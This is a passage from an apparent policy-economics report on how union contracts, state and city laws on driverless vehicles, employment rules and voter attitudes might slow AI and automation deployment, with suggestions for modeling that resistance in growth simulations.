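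The form of payment matters as much as the amount. Both arrangements compensated workers, but under the New York award companies paid a royalty on each ton they moved in containers, which worked like a tax on the new method. On the West Coast, employers made an annual payment that did not depend on how many machines they installed. In a simulation, the West Coast bargain would raise k, the speed of deployment, because it removed work rules that had limited the use of machines.

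A union may also find it hard to renegotiate a bargain it has made. In 2023, West Coast dockworkers reached a tentative agreement that set the number of mechanics at automated terminals. Local unions in Southern California had also wanted larger crews for some equipment, but S&P Global reported that the dockworkers' union had little success in offsetting its past concessions on automation.

The effect of the East Coast restrictions on output depends on how productive automated ports are. A McKinsey survey published in 2018 found that automation cut operating expenses by 15 to 35 percent but also cut productivity by 7 to 15 percent. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Both results predate recent AI, and ports that automate may differ in other ways from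 those that don't. Still, the findings suggest that the restrictions have so far protected wages at some cost to terminal owners without greatly reducing the amount of cargo handled. If better software made automated ports much faster, the restrictions would limit output more.

An appendix to the port contract presents the workers' side of this argument. It lists cameras, sensors and anti-sway systems that can help a human operator place containers with gaps of only two inches, with precision comparable to automation. If this claim is right, keeping a human in control adds a wage but reduces throughput only slightly. The claim would have to hold until 2030 for the clause to remain inexpensive.

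### Layoff terms in newsrooms and city halls

AI clauses spread to other workplaces in 2026, and several cover workers whose jobs are automated. Oakland, California, must offer city workers retraining or a transfer before laying them off because of AI. At CBS News 24/7, the network's streaming news service, employees who lose their jobs to AI receive 1.5 times the usual severance. Film directors negotiated an employer-funded training program and more authority over AI-generated footage, according to Mondaq.

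Oakland's rule could prevent job losses without changing deployment. If software takes over part of a clerk's work, the city can move her to another department. A simulation that bases resistance on the number of AI systems in use would then exaggerate the backlash, while one that bases it on job losses would show less resistance, and perhaps faster adoption in later years because workers had less to fear. These effects would last only as long as the city had other work to offer.

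The CBS term adds a one-time cost to a dismissal. For example, an employee entitled to 26 weeks of severance would receive 39 under the AI provision, which costs the employer an extra quarter of a year's pay. If software does her job for 40 percent of her salary, the employer saves 60 percent of it each year and recovers the extra cost in about five months. The provision helps the employee but would hardly slow a profitable layoff. An employer might also attribute the layoff to falling revenue, and the union could then have to prove that AI was the cause.

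Unions in Ontario could not win even advance notice of AI use, because arbitrators refused to require it. Where public employees cannot strike, arbitrators often set disputed contract terms, and in Canada they generally try to reproduce what the two sides would have negotiated themselves. That approach makes it hard for a union to win a new kind of clause before other unions have negotiated it. Public-sector resistance might therefore begin slowly and spread faster once a few contracts set a precedent.

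### What each kind of clause does to deployment

The clauses differ in the quantity they change in a simulation, and a negotiated contract usually combines several of them.

| Effect | Examples | Change in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No fully automated terminals; one operator per yard crane at busy times | Some tasks stay with people while the contract lasts |
| Consent | Writers may refuse AI that writes; actors must agree to many uses of a replica | Deployment depends on what workers will accept |
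| Notice | Reports of paid licenses for AI training | No direct change, but the union can bargain with better information |
| Higher replacement cost | Full fee for reworking an AI draft; 1.5 session fees for a synthetic in a commercial | Employers switch to AI later, or not at all |
| Compensation | Retraining, severance, the 1960 West Coast fund | Workers have less reason to resist |

Some provisions belong in more than one row. Container royalties compensate dockworkers and raise the cost of containers, and severance does both on a smaller scale. Bargaining over synthetic actors begins with notice, but the threat of damages gives the union some of the power of a right of consent.

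The writers' experience suggests that demands for bans weaken during negotiations. Their guild asked for prohibitions and got a pay rule, a right to refuse and meetings. The actors' contract includes a general preference for human performers, with an exception for synthetic performers of sufficient value. The dockworkers kept a prohibition, but they already had one in their previous contract and could close every port from Maine to Texas. Modeling each union demand as a ban would therefore overstate resistance. It would be better to make the type of clause depend on organizing capacity, with prohibitions only where a strike can stop most of an industry.

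The contracts also contain measures to keep employers from escaping a restriction by moving equipment or data to a company outside the contract. Port employers who sell the trailers that carry containers must make the buyer keep union mechanics until September 2030. A film producer that transfers a digital replica remains responsible for how the new owner uses it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the contract's terms. These measures slow such evasion but cannot stop a nonunion competitor from using its own machines.

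### Bargaining before the jobs disappear

Most of these restrictions responded to displacement that workers feared but that had not yet happened. ChatGPT had been public for about five months when the writers went on strike, and the studios thought it was too early to negotiate over AI. The actors won rules on synthetic performers before studios routinely used them. East Coast dockworkers won a ban on full automation while they were still operating the terminals. The Stein award is a partial exception, because companies were already moving containers packed by outside workers.

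Unions also negotiated the 2026 severance and retraining clauses in advance, although workers receive the benefits only when their jobs are at risk. Past job losses are therefore a poor trigger for union resistance in a simulation. A better trigger would combine what AI can visibly do with workers' expectation that their employer will use it.

The political lag then depends largely on the contract calendar. The writers' old agreement happened to expire on May 1, 2023, and they had a new one with AI terms by the end of September, ten months after ChatGPT appeared. If their agreement had instead begun a month before ChatGPT did, they might have waited almost three years for the chance to strike over it. When a new technology is equally likely to appear at any point in a contract, the average lag is

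T/2 + n

where T is the length of the contract and n is the time that negotiations and any strike take after it expires. With n at about five months, as it was for the writers in 2023, the average lag is 1.9 years for a three-year contract, 2.4 years for a four-year contract and 3.4 years for a six-year contract. The last figure exceeds the median takeoff in Davidson's simulation, so a union with a six-year contract might not get to bargain until takeoff was over.

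Film contracts used to last three years, but the current ones last four. The writers' agreement runs until May 1, 2030, the actors' until June 30 and the dockworkers' until September 30 of that year. Until then, the clauses remain largely as written, and how much they restrict automation depends on how quickly AI improves. The writers' guild can ask for changes at twice-yearly meetings, but studios don't have to make them. In 2030, three unions with a record of striking could make new demands within five months of each other. A simulation that adjusted resistance smoothly every month would miss both the years of little change and the possible surge in resistance in 2030.

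These examples come from unions strong enough to negotiate, so they provide little evidence of how soon workers without a union would respond. They also cannot show how much AI the employers would have adopted without the clauses, because no otherwise comparable studio or port system operated without them.

### How much of the economy contracts can reach

In 2024, unions represented 11.1 percent of US wage and salary workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Membership was 32.2 percent in the public sector but 5.9 percent in the private sector. It was even lower in finance and in professional and technical services, where many people do office work that AI may take over early. Automation may reduce the number of union members, so simulations should allow union coverage to change over time.

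Coverage is much wider in some other countries. Across the OECD, collective agreements cover about a third of employees. In Austria and France they cover nearly all employees, because the agreements often apply to employers whose workers have not joined a union. The same AI clause could therefore affect a much larger share of work in France than in the United States.

But average coverage does not measure the share of tasks that contracts can protect. Suppose 100 companies provide the same accounting service, and unions at 11 of them forbid the use of AI. The other 89 can automate, lower their prices and take customers from the 11. The service does not become scarce, so the restriction does not limit the economy. If a single contract covered every company providing the service, customers would have no alternative, and the protected task could become a weak link.

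The port contract comes closer to the second case. It covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports along the East and Gulf Coasts, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. A shipper can still send goods through another coast or another country, but at a cost. The film contracts bind the major studios, while a small producer outside them can use synthetic actors freely. A modeler should therefore record whether customers can get the same task done elsewhere, since a few thousand workers at a bottleneck may hold back more output than millions in scattered workplaces. Laws can restrict automation where contracts don't, which is one reason unions have asked legislatures to restrict driverless vehicles.

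None of these contracts limits how capable AI can become. The terms most relevant to AI capability in a growth simulation cover the licensing of scripts and performances as training data, and they entitle the unions only to notice and a discussion. A studio can license this material without the unions' consent.

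## Bans, permits and employment laws that answer job loss

A law can restrict automation at companies that have never signed a union contract. Driverless vehicles are the clearest case, because they replace one identifiable worker, the driver, and US legislators have repeatedly tried to keep that worker in the vehicle. Governors and mayors have vetoed several of these attempts, but older rules still keep driverless vehicles out of some large US markets.

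### Bills that put a driver in the truck

Four measures passed a legislature or city council between 2023 and 2026 and then met a veto.

| Measure | Requirement | Stated motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2023) | For five years, a driver in the cab of autonomous trucks on public roads | Safety and jobs | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023 |
| California AB 2286 (2024) | A human operator in autonomous vehicles of 10,000 pounds or more | Safety and jobs | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
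| Colorado HB 1122 (2025) | A licensed commercial driver in automated commercial vehicles | Safety and jobs | Governor Jared Polis vetoed it in May 2025 |
| Minneapolis ordinance (2026) | A licensed monitor in the driver's seat of every robotaxi | Safety and jobs | Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it in October 2026 |

All four addressed job losses that supporters expected but that had not yet happened. The head of the California Labor Federation estimated that removing drivers from trucks would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state, Fortune (2023) reported. At the time, California did not allow driverless heavy trucks at all.

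The California Assembly approved the 2023 bill 69 to 4 and the Senate 36 to 2, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Colorado's bill passed 55 to 9 and 27 to 8, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. These majorities exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but neither legislature overrode its governor. A simulation that adopted a restriction whenever most legislators wanted one would have imposed a ban in both states.

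Adding a governor to the simulation changes the political lag. If a legislature passes a ban in half of all years and governors sign a quarter of such bills, the average wait is eight years. But the chances aren't independent from year to year, since a governor who vetoed one bill will probably veto the next. Opponents of automation may therefore get no ban until an election replaces the governor, then get one soon afterward. In 2026, Colorado lawmakers tried to get around the governor's veto by adding a provision to let voters decide on a ban, but they then removed it and sent Polis another bill, this time for trucks over 26,000 pounds, according to Land Line's *States move to slam brakes on self-driving trucks*.

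The Colorado bills would have imposed a fine of $1,000 for a first offense and $2,000 for a second, doubling with every further offense, according to the official summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Motor Vehicle* (2025). A tenth offense would have cost $512,000. A port operator might treat the flat daily penalty in the dockworkers' contract as a cost of doing business, but the Colorado fine would soon have grown too large for any truck operator to treat that way.

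### Rules that stayed after the vetoes

California still prohibited driverless trucks after Newsom's vetoes. In *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom noted that 35 jurisdictions had authorized testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state still actively prohibiting them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles lifted the prohibition on April 28, 2026. A modeler who took the 2023 veto to mean that California had no restriction would have been wrong for more than two and a half years.

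Newsom had argued in his *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023) that the department already had enough authority to regulate the trucks. He also ordered a state agency to study how to reduce their effect on employment. The rules that followed concern safety. A manufacturer must test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to use them commercially, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If each truck covers 100,000 miles a year, a company with 20 trucks could finish in six months, while a company with two would need five years.

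This is a fixed friction, since the required mileage doesn't depend on how many drivers lose their jobs. Kentucky's 2024 law is an even simpler example. It required a human aboard automated trucks heavier than 62,000 pounds until the end of July 2026, according to Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights*. The governor opposed opening the roads to such trucks, so legislators had to override his veto to pass the law. In 2026, another Kentucky bill proposed making the driver requirement permanent, which shows that a fixed delay can lead to a new political dispute when it ends.

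California's rules could also change. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, promised to fight them in court and in politics. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reported that several candidates for governor had criticized the rules, though a transportation lawyer interviewed for the article thought undoing years of rulemaking would be difficult.

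Another California law, SB 1246, regulates how companies operate driverless vehicles but does not require people to do the driving. Labor organizations supported the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2026. From July 2028, remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a license valid in California, and companies must send local technicians to vehicles that crash or block traffic, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The law will create or keep some jobs and raise the cost of each vehicle. In a simulation, it belongs with the other costs of replacing workers, and its effect on deployment would be small if one remote driver could oversee many vehicles.

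### A monitor in the driver's seat

The Minneapolis ordinance came closer to a ban. Robin Wonsley, one of its sponsors, said it was about public safety and "protecting immigrant workers from losing their jobs to automation," according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*. The council approved it 7 to 6 on October 1, 2026, eleven months after vehicles from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, appeared in the city. The mayor vetoed it, and on October 15 supporters failed to get the nine votes they needed to override the veto, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares*.

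Waymo called the measure a de facto ban, and the arithmetic supports that description, at least at first. Suppose a human driver costs $20 an hour, the automated system costs $8 and a monitor earns a minimum wage of $16. Without the rule, automation saves $12 an hour. With the rule, which adds the monitor's wage, the robotaxi costs $24 an hour, so nobody would replace the driver. If the system's cost fell to $1, the robotaxi would cost $17 and the company would switch. The city would still have as many people in driver's seats, but they would earn $16 an hour instead of $20. A simulation that counted only jobs would not show this loss of pay.

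The rule would become stricter if vehicles lost their manual controls, because it required the monitor to have immediate access to steering, braking and acceleration. That is impossible in a car without a steering wheel. AP (2026) reported in July that federal regulators had begun taking steps to allow such cars.

Frey defended his veto by comparing drivers to elevator operators, whose occupation disappeared without anyone banning automatic elevators. His veto letter, quoted in FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), also mentioned passengers with disabilities whose drivers had refused service animals or wheelchairs, and riders who feared assault. A ban on driverless vehicles therefore creates opponents besides the companies that make them, and a simulation that weighed only workers' lost wages against companies' profits would omit these passengers.

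### Why existing law usually survives

New York's drivers only had to stop a change in the law, because the state already requires a licensed driver to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel, a rule that predates robotaxis. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February 2026. Her spokesman said it lacked support in the legislature, according to Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026).

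The head of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance opposed even a plan that excluded New York City, because drivers who lost their jobs upstate would compete for work in the city. Roy and Saha's two-sector model predicts this kind of opposition, but the New York drivers organized before any such competition began.

According to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026), opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions had kept Waymo's commercial service out of New York City as of June 2026. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) counted more than $15 million in state lobbying by the two companies in the first half of the year. But $12.7 million of this came from an Uber-backed group that wanted changes to insurance law, so the total is a poor measure of how hard the companies pushed for robotaxis.

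Massachusetts had also not yet passed a law allowing driverless cars as of October 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026). A year earlier, two Boston councilors had proposed barring commercial service until a committee that included union representatives had studied its effects on traffic and employment. Any permit issued after the study would have required a human safety operator, according to Reason's *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos* (2025). Bills in the state legislature would instead have legalized the cars and stopped cities from regulating them.

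In a July 2026 press release, *DC TEAMSTERS, LABOR COALITION DEMAND CITY COUNCIL REJECT ANTI-WORKER WAYMO BILL*, Teamsters Local 639 claimed that bills to legalize driverless cars had failed that year in every state where legislators introduced them. The union is an interested party, but its claim has some independent support from Missouri, where a legalization bill passed the House but never reached a final vote in the Senate. The Teamsters have done less well at getting new restrictions passed. Bloomberg Law's *Polis Vetoes Bill Restricting Self-Driving Trucks in Colorado* (2025) described the union's national campaign for human-driver bills as having had limited success.

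The same organizing capacity can therefore produce opposite results, depending on the law already in force. A simulation should start each state with its actual law and require more than a small shift in opinion to change that law in either direction. Otherwise, it would assign New York's drivers far more influence than Colorado's truckers, even though the truckers persuaded a much larger share of their legislature.

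### Florida, and places that allowed the vehicles

Florida law treats the automated system as the vehicle's operator and requires no licensed person on board, according to Legal Reader's *Florida Has Welcomed Driverless Cars*. Waymo already offered public rides in Miami and Orlando when its testing in Tampa set off a local debate about safety, which DeVine covered in *Waymo expansion* (July 2026). Tampa could do little about the testing because the state regulates the vehicles.

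Florida legislators introduced two bills in 2026 to change this for commercial vehicles. One would require a licensed human operator in autonomous vehicles that carry goods or passengers. The other would ban autonomous trucks from delivering goods directly to businesses unless a licensed human operator was aboard. The second bill would mostly affect the last part of a trip, so a trucking company might automate highway driving and hire local drivers for deliveries.

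Waymo kept expanding despite refusals in some places. It offered driverless rides in five cities in July 2025 and was operating in ten by June 2026. In October, the company counted fifteen. Truck developers based in California took their testing to Texas. These figures don't measure how fast the companies would have grown without restrictions, but they show that a local ban can move deployment without reducing the national total.

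Suppose a company can build 2,000 robotaxis a year. Cities that allow them have room for 10,000, and cities that ban them have room for another 10,000. For the first five years, the bans don't reduce the national fleet. After that, the fleet stays at 10,000 instead of growing to 20,000 over the next five years. A modeler who measured the effect of the bans only in the first five years would wrongly conclude that they never limit the fleet.

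When a national government refuses to allow a technology, companies cannot deploy it elsewhere in the country. India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2017 and again in 2023 that he would not allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. No company had yet replaced Indian drivers with them. A minister's statement is easier to reverse than a statute. Low wages also give companies less reason to replace drivers in India than in the United States, so a simulation that attributed the whole delay in adoption to Gadkari's refusal would exaggerate the effect of politics.

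### A compromise in Washington, DC

A bill before the council of the District of Columbia combines a restriction with compensation. Its November 2026 version would allow driverless service but limit each company to 200 vehicles and the whole city to 800, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). An earlier version let the transportation department raise the limit. Under the new one, only another law could raise it, even if the technology improved.

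The bill would also give rideshare drivers the right to organize and bargain collectively, which independent contractors generally lack under federal labor law. In a simulation, this would make it easier for drivers to organize just as the technology begins to threaten their jobs. They could later bargain for a lower ceiling or higher payments.

The bill's payments are small. Companies would owe 7.5 cents per mile, and during the first three years a quarter of the revenue, after administrative costs, would go to retraining displaced drivers. If all 800 vehicles drove 50,000 miles a year, the fee would raise $3 million annually and provide at most $750,000 for retraining, or $750 per driver if 1,000 lost their work. The bill would help drivers much more by limiting the fleet, and so preventing displacement, than by funding retraining.

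Rogers expects that paid service could not begin before 2028 even if the council passed the bill in 2026. Most of this delay comes from budget approval, congressional review and the permit process, which would take just as long if no driver objected.

### Employment laws

Laws on dismissal cover many occupations at once, but several of them affect how employers carry out layoffs more than whether they automate. In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Under such a rule, an employer can still replace a department with AI as long as a person makes the decision. The ban protects a small part of a manager's job and adds the cost of a review, so it would hardly change AI deployment in a growth simulation.

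Reporting requirements do not directly affect deployment either. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large US companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. These reports could shorten the lag between job losses and a political response, because voters and legislators would learn of the losses sooner. The reports would omit any AI-related layoffs that companies attributed to weak sales.

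A tax on automation would directly affect an employer's decision to automate. A fixed rate would deter employers less as AI improves, but a rate that rose with national job losses would be the purest form of endogenous resistance. It would work much like the container royalty that New York's dockworkers could renegotiate in the 1960s.

Chinese courts and arbitrators have reportedly ruled against employers that dismissed workers after adopting AI. China's Labor Contract Law allows an employer to end a contract when a major change in circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms. In the reported rulings, adopting AI did not count as such a change, because the employer had chosen to do it. Unlawfully dismissed workers can ask for their job back or receive twice the usual severance of a month's pay for each year of service.

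An employee with ten years of service would receive 20 months' pay instead of 10. If AI saved the employer 60 percent of her salary, it would take almost 17 months of savings to cover the additional payment. This is a much stronger deterrent than the AI severance at CBS News 24/7. The rulings make rapid displacement expensive, but employers can mostly avoid the additional payments by automating gradually, such as by retraining workers, waiting for them to leave or automating the jobs of new employees first.

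### What legislators talk about

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, measured how often legislators discuss restricting AI. They collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries were mostly rich and middle-income democracies, including the United States, India, Brazil, Germany, Japan and Kenya.

A search for words related to AI and automation in many languages found 19,411 speeches. Google's AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then selected the 5,317 that concerned work. It labeled each speech by whether the speaker treated AI as a threat or an opportunity, and by which responses the speaker favored, up to a maximum of two. The model was not given the speaker's party, so it could not rely on the party's reputation.

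Human coders checked a sample of the model's labels. On 538 speeches, the model agreed with the lead coder 97.8 percent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. Its score for identifying responses was 0.878 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.828 on a smaller set with many cases chosen to be difficult. The labels are reliable enough to compare broad categories, but not to settle small differences.

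| Response | Share of all responses mentioned |
|---|---|
| Enabling AI and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation | 2.3% |

Even the 21.8 percent overstates the interest in protecting jobs, because the category includes any rule on the terms of deployment. Its largest topic, at 36.1 percent of the category, was copyright and the protection of media and creative work. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2 percent. Taking 27.2 percent of 21.8 percent suggests that only about 6 percent of all responses concerned such safeguards. The estimate is rough because Chueri and Törnberg treat their breakdown by topic as exploratory.

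Legislators hardly mentioned compensation, even though the category included unemployment insurance, shorter working hours and basic income. This fits poorly with political theories in which governments compensate the losers from automation to win their support. One reason may be that few people had yet lost jobs to AI. Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible displacement could make compensation more prominent. Many countries also already have unemployment insurance, which pays displaced workers without a new debate. A simulation should therefore include existing benefits from the start but not assume that governments will quickly add generous new ones.

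Parties differed sharply over whether to restrict AI. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis described AI as a threat to work, and the radical left's main response was restriction. Green parties split evenly between restricting AI and enabling it. Social democrats, who have historical ties to unions, leaned toward enabling it. So did the radical right, although studies have repeatedly found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties. Job losses could therefore increase the vote for a party that does not want to restrict AI.

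Governing parties were also more favorable to AI than opposition parties, after adjusting for ideology, country and year. The vetoes in California and Colorado, where governors blocked bills that large majorities of legislators supported, fit this pattern, though the study doesn't show that taking office changes a party's position. If the pattern holds, an opposition party that wins on a promise to restrict AI may do less than it promised.

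The study's combined figures show that the share of speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2 percent in 2023 to just under 0.6 percent in early 2026. The share roughly tripled, but the topic was still minor, and the increase began from too low a level for a modeler to safely extend the trend. Speech counts also don't measure lawmaking, since a legislature can pass a restriction after very little debate.

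### Refusals of data centers

Local governments can affect AI more directly by refusing or pausing data centers, as happened in Texas in August 2026. Residents usually object to the centers' use of power and water and to the risk of higher electricity bills. Fewer data centers mean less computing power in a simulation whatever the motive, but a modeler who attributed the refusals to job loss would predict future ones incorrectly.

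Suppose a state refuses 10 of 100 proposed data centers in a year when AI eliminates 10,000 jobs. A simulation that attributes the refusals to job losses would use a rate of one refusal per 1,000 jobs lost. If AI eliminated 50,000 jobs the next year, the simulation would predict 50 refusals out of another 100 proposals. But if residents' worry about their electricity bills caused the refusals, the number would stay near 10 unless the centers' demand for power also changed.

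If a simulation wrongly assumes that layoffs lead communities to refuse data centers, its whole result could change. As AI eliminated jobs, communities would block data centers and takeoff would slow sharply. In reality, opposition might weaken during the same years if developers supplied their own electricity or paid residents' bills.

It would also lead to the wrong remedy. A family whose electricity bill had gone up might be helped by a new power line, but not by severance for office workers. Data centers are often far from the offices where AI might replace people, so the two groups may not vote in the same district.

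Concern about job loss and opposition to data centers overlap somewhat in national politics. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. A few months later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centers, as Chueri and Törnberg note. Job losses could therefore strengthen a campaign that began over water or power. A modeler could make refusals depend mainly on construction and electricity prices, and to a lesser extent on job losses.

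### Pressure against restriction

The US federal government, by contrast, is trying to make driverless vehicles easier to deploy. The Transportation Department's strategy for automated vehicles, released in September 2026, creates no binding duties but announces exemptions and new safety standards meant to serve that goal. Federal approval of a car without a steering wheel does not by itself cancel New York's requirement that a driver hold the wheel, but it gives manufacturers a reason to ask Congress to override state rules that their vehicles can't meet.

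Some members of Congress have tried to block state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump has also refused to restrain AI nationally, so a federal rule that replaced state laws under his administration would probably be weaker than the strictest state laws.

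Support for states' authority to regulate AI crosses party lines, but its supporters don't necessarily want to slow automation. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed the efforts in Congress because they would take away states' right to protect their residents, according to WOKV's *Florida’s Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights clears Senate hurdle*. The Florida bill he supported would require companies to disclose when customers are dealing with AI and let parents opt out of having AI teach their children. It would do little to preserve jobs, and Florida's roads remained open to driverless cars.

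In a simulation, a federal law that overrode state rules would remove many restrictions at once, and deployment could jump if capability had far outpaced it. Companies would gain more from such a law as that gap widened, so lobbying for it might grow along with the resistance. Union contracts could survive, because a law that cancels state regulations does not necessarily cancel private agreements. Dockworkers might therefore keep the restrictions in their contracts after truck drivers had lost the protection of state rules.

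## What surveys and elections show about voters facing automation

Voters who worry about automation can slow it only if they act on that worry. Their survey answers often differ from their behavior, as seen in petitions, elections and union membership, so a simulation that turned those answers directly into restrictions would exaggerate resistance.

### From worry to a signature

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Among those who read no political message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 24 percent expected an increase, and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. They knew little about the technology, and only 24 percent could say that systems such as ChatGPT work by prediction.

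The researchers then tested whether a politician could turn this pessimism into action. They randomly assigned respondents to read either nothing or one of three statements by an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers. Respondents could then say whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. A link at the end of the survey took them to the petition they had chosen.

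| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No significant change |

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each group and the people who read nothing. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but the reduction came from the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to a campaign against automation, made people more likely to demand intervention but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign.

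All of these effects are on what people said they would do. Almost 43 percent of respondents said they would sign a petition, but about 3 percent did. A model based on the first figure would overestimate the number of activists about 14-fold, even for an action as easy as signing an online petition. The study design may explain part of the gap, because the polling company did not let the researchers offer the link right after the question. The researchers also could not match signatures to statements, so it is unknown whether the pessimistic statement affected signing.

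Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. Most signers therefore wanted governments to promote AI as well as protect workers from it. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer affected policy preferences. In a simulation, the effect of a single speech should fade within months unless events or further campaigning renew it.

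### Paying workers or limiting machines

Voters who want the government to respond to job losses may want it to help the workers, restrict the machines or do both. In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) tested how the cause of the losses affects this choice. They showed Americans a realistic news article about layoffs at a car plant. In some versions, machines from an American or a foreign company replaced the workers, and in others the jobs moved to another state or another country.

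Respondents then rated their support for redistribution, such as unemployment benefits, and for restricting the cause of the job losses, such as with a tariff or a limit on automation. They put more weight on redistribution when American machines replaced the workers than when the jobs went abroad. They leaned more toward restriction when the machines were foreign than when they were American.

Chaudoin and Mangini attribute the pattern to economic nationalism, which they define as a preference for national self-sufficiency. A tariff protects both jobs and self-sufficiency, but a limit on American automation protects jobs at the expense of an industry in which the United States leads. Populist politicians can therefore unite their supporters against imports more easily than against machines. By April 2020, Donald Trump had mentioned automation, robots or technology in 29 tweets, and trade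 or tariffs in at least 528.

If the pattern holds for AI, Americans who lose jobs to American AI would ask for compensation more than for bans, while the same losses would lead to more demand for restrictions in countries that import their AI. But the experiment measured support for compensation relative to support for restrictions, so large layoffs could still increase support for both.

Workers may also answer differently when the threatened job is their own. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution. In Chaudoin and Mangini's article, the threatened jobs were other people's, at a car plant. A modeler could assume that displacement of other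 workers raises demand for compensation, while a threat to workers' own jobs raises demand for restriction, though two experiments are weak evidence for this rule.

Fear of automation makes workers angrier, but it may also lower the compensation they would accept to leave their jobs. *What is Work For?* surveyed 8,234 adults in four countries. About 75 percent of workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, and 20 percent would refuse even 120 percent of it. Workers who thought AI more likely to automate their job asked for less, by 2 to 4 percent of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat (a measure of how far answers typically fall from the average). The survey can't establish that fear is the cause, because pessimistic people might both fear AI and settle for less.

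Fear was also associated with distrust of politics. Among workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, pessimism about politics and the belief that the system is "rigged" rose most steeply for those who valued work for its purpose, companionship or status. Such distrust can lead people to vote for a radical party or not to vote at all.

### Robots, radical votes and missing voters

AI has not yet displaced enough workers for researchers to measure how displacement changes elections, so the best evidence comes from studies of industrial robots. Researchers estimate a region's exposure to robots by multiplying each industry's share of local employment by the number of robots that industry added per worker, then adding the results. If a tenth of local workers make cars and the car industry adds 20 robots per 1,000 workers, car making contributes 2 robots per 1,000 workers to the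 region's exposure. Local problems, such as a weakening union, could affect both robot adoption and voting. Researchers studying the US therefore use robot adoption in European industries to isolate the part of US adoption that comes from better technology.

*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), a study of automation and voting in Western Europe, is part of a body of research that links exposure to robots with support for the right, especially the radical right. Several studies suggest that robots increased the vote for Trump in the United States in 2016. Such votes may not lead to restrictions, since radical-right parties in parliament lean toward enabling AI.

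Exposure to robots also seems to keep people from voting. In *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (2023), Chugunova, Keller and Samila compared US counties over two periods, 2000 to 2008 and 2008 to 2016. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered turnout by about 1 percentage point, or 13 voters for every 1,000 workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo had earlier found that each additional robot eliminates about 6 jobs. Turnout therefore fell by about two voters for every job lost, so the effect on voting must have reached people who were still working.

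Chinese imports reduced household incomes by about as much as robots did, but they did not lower turnout and may have raised it slightly in elections to the House of Representatives. Loss of income alone therefore doesn't explain why people exposed to robots stopped voting.

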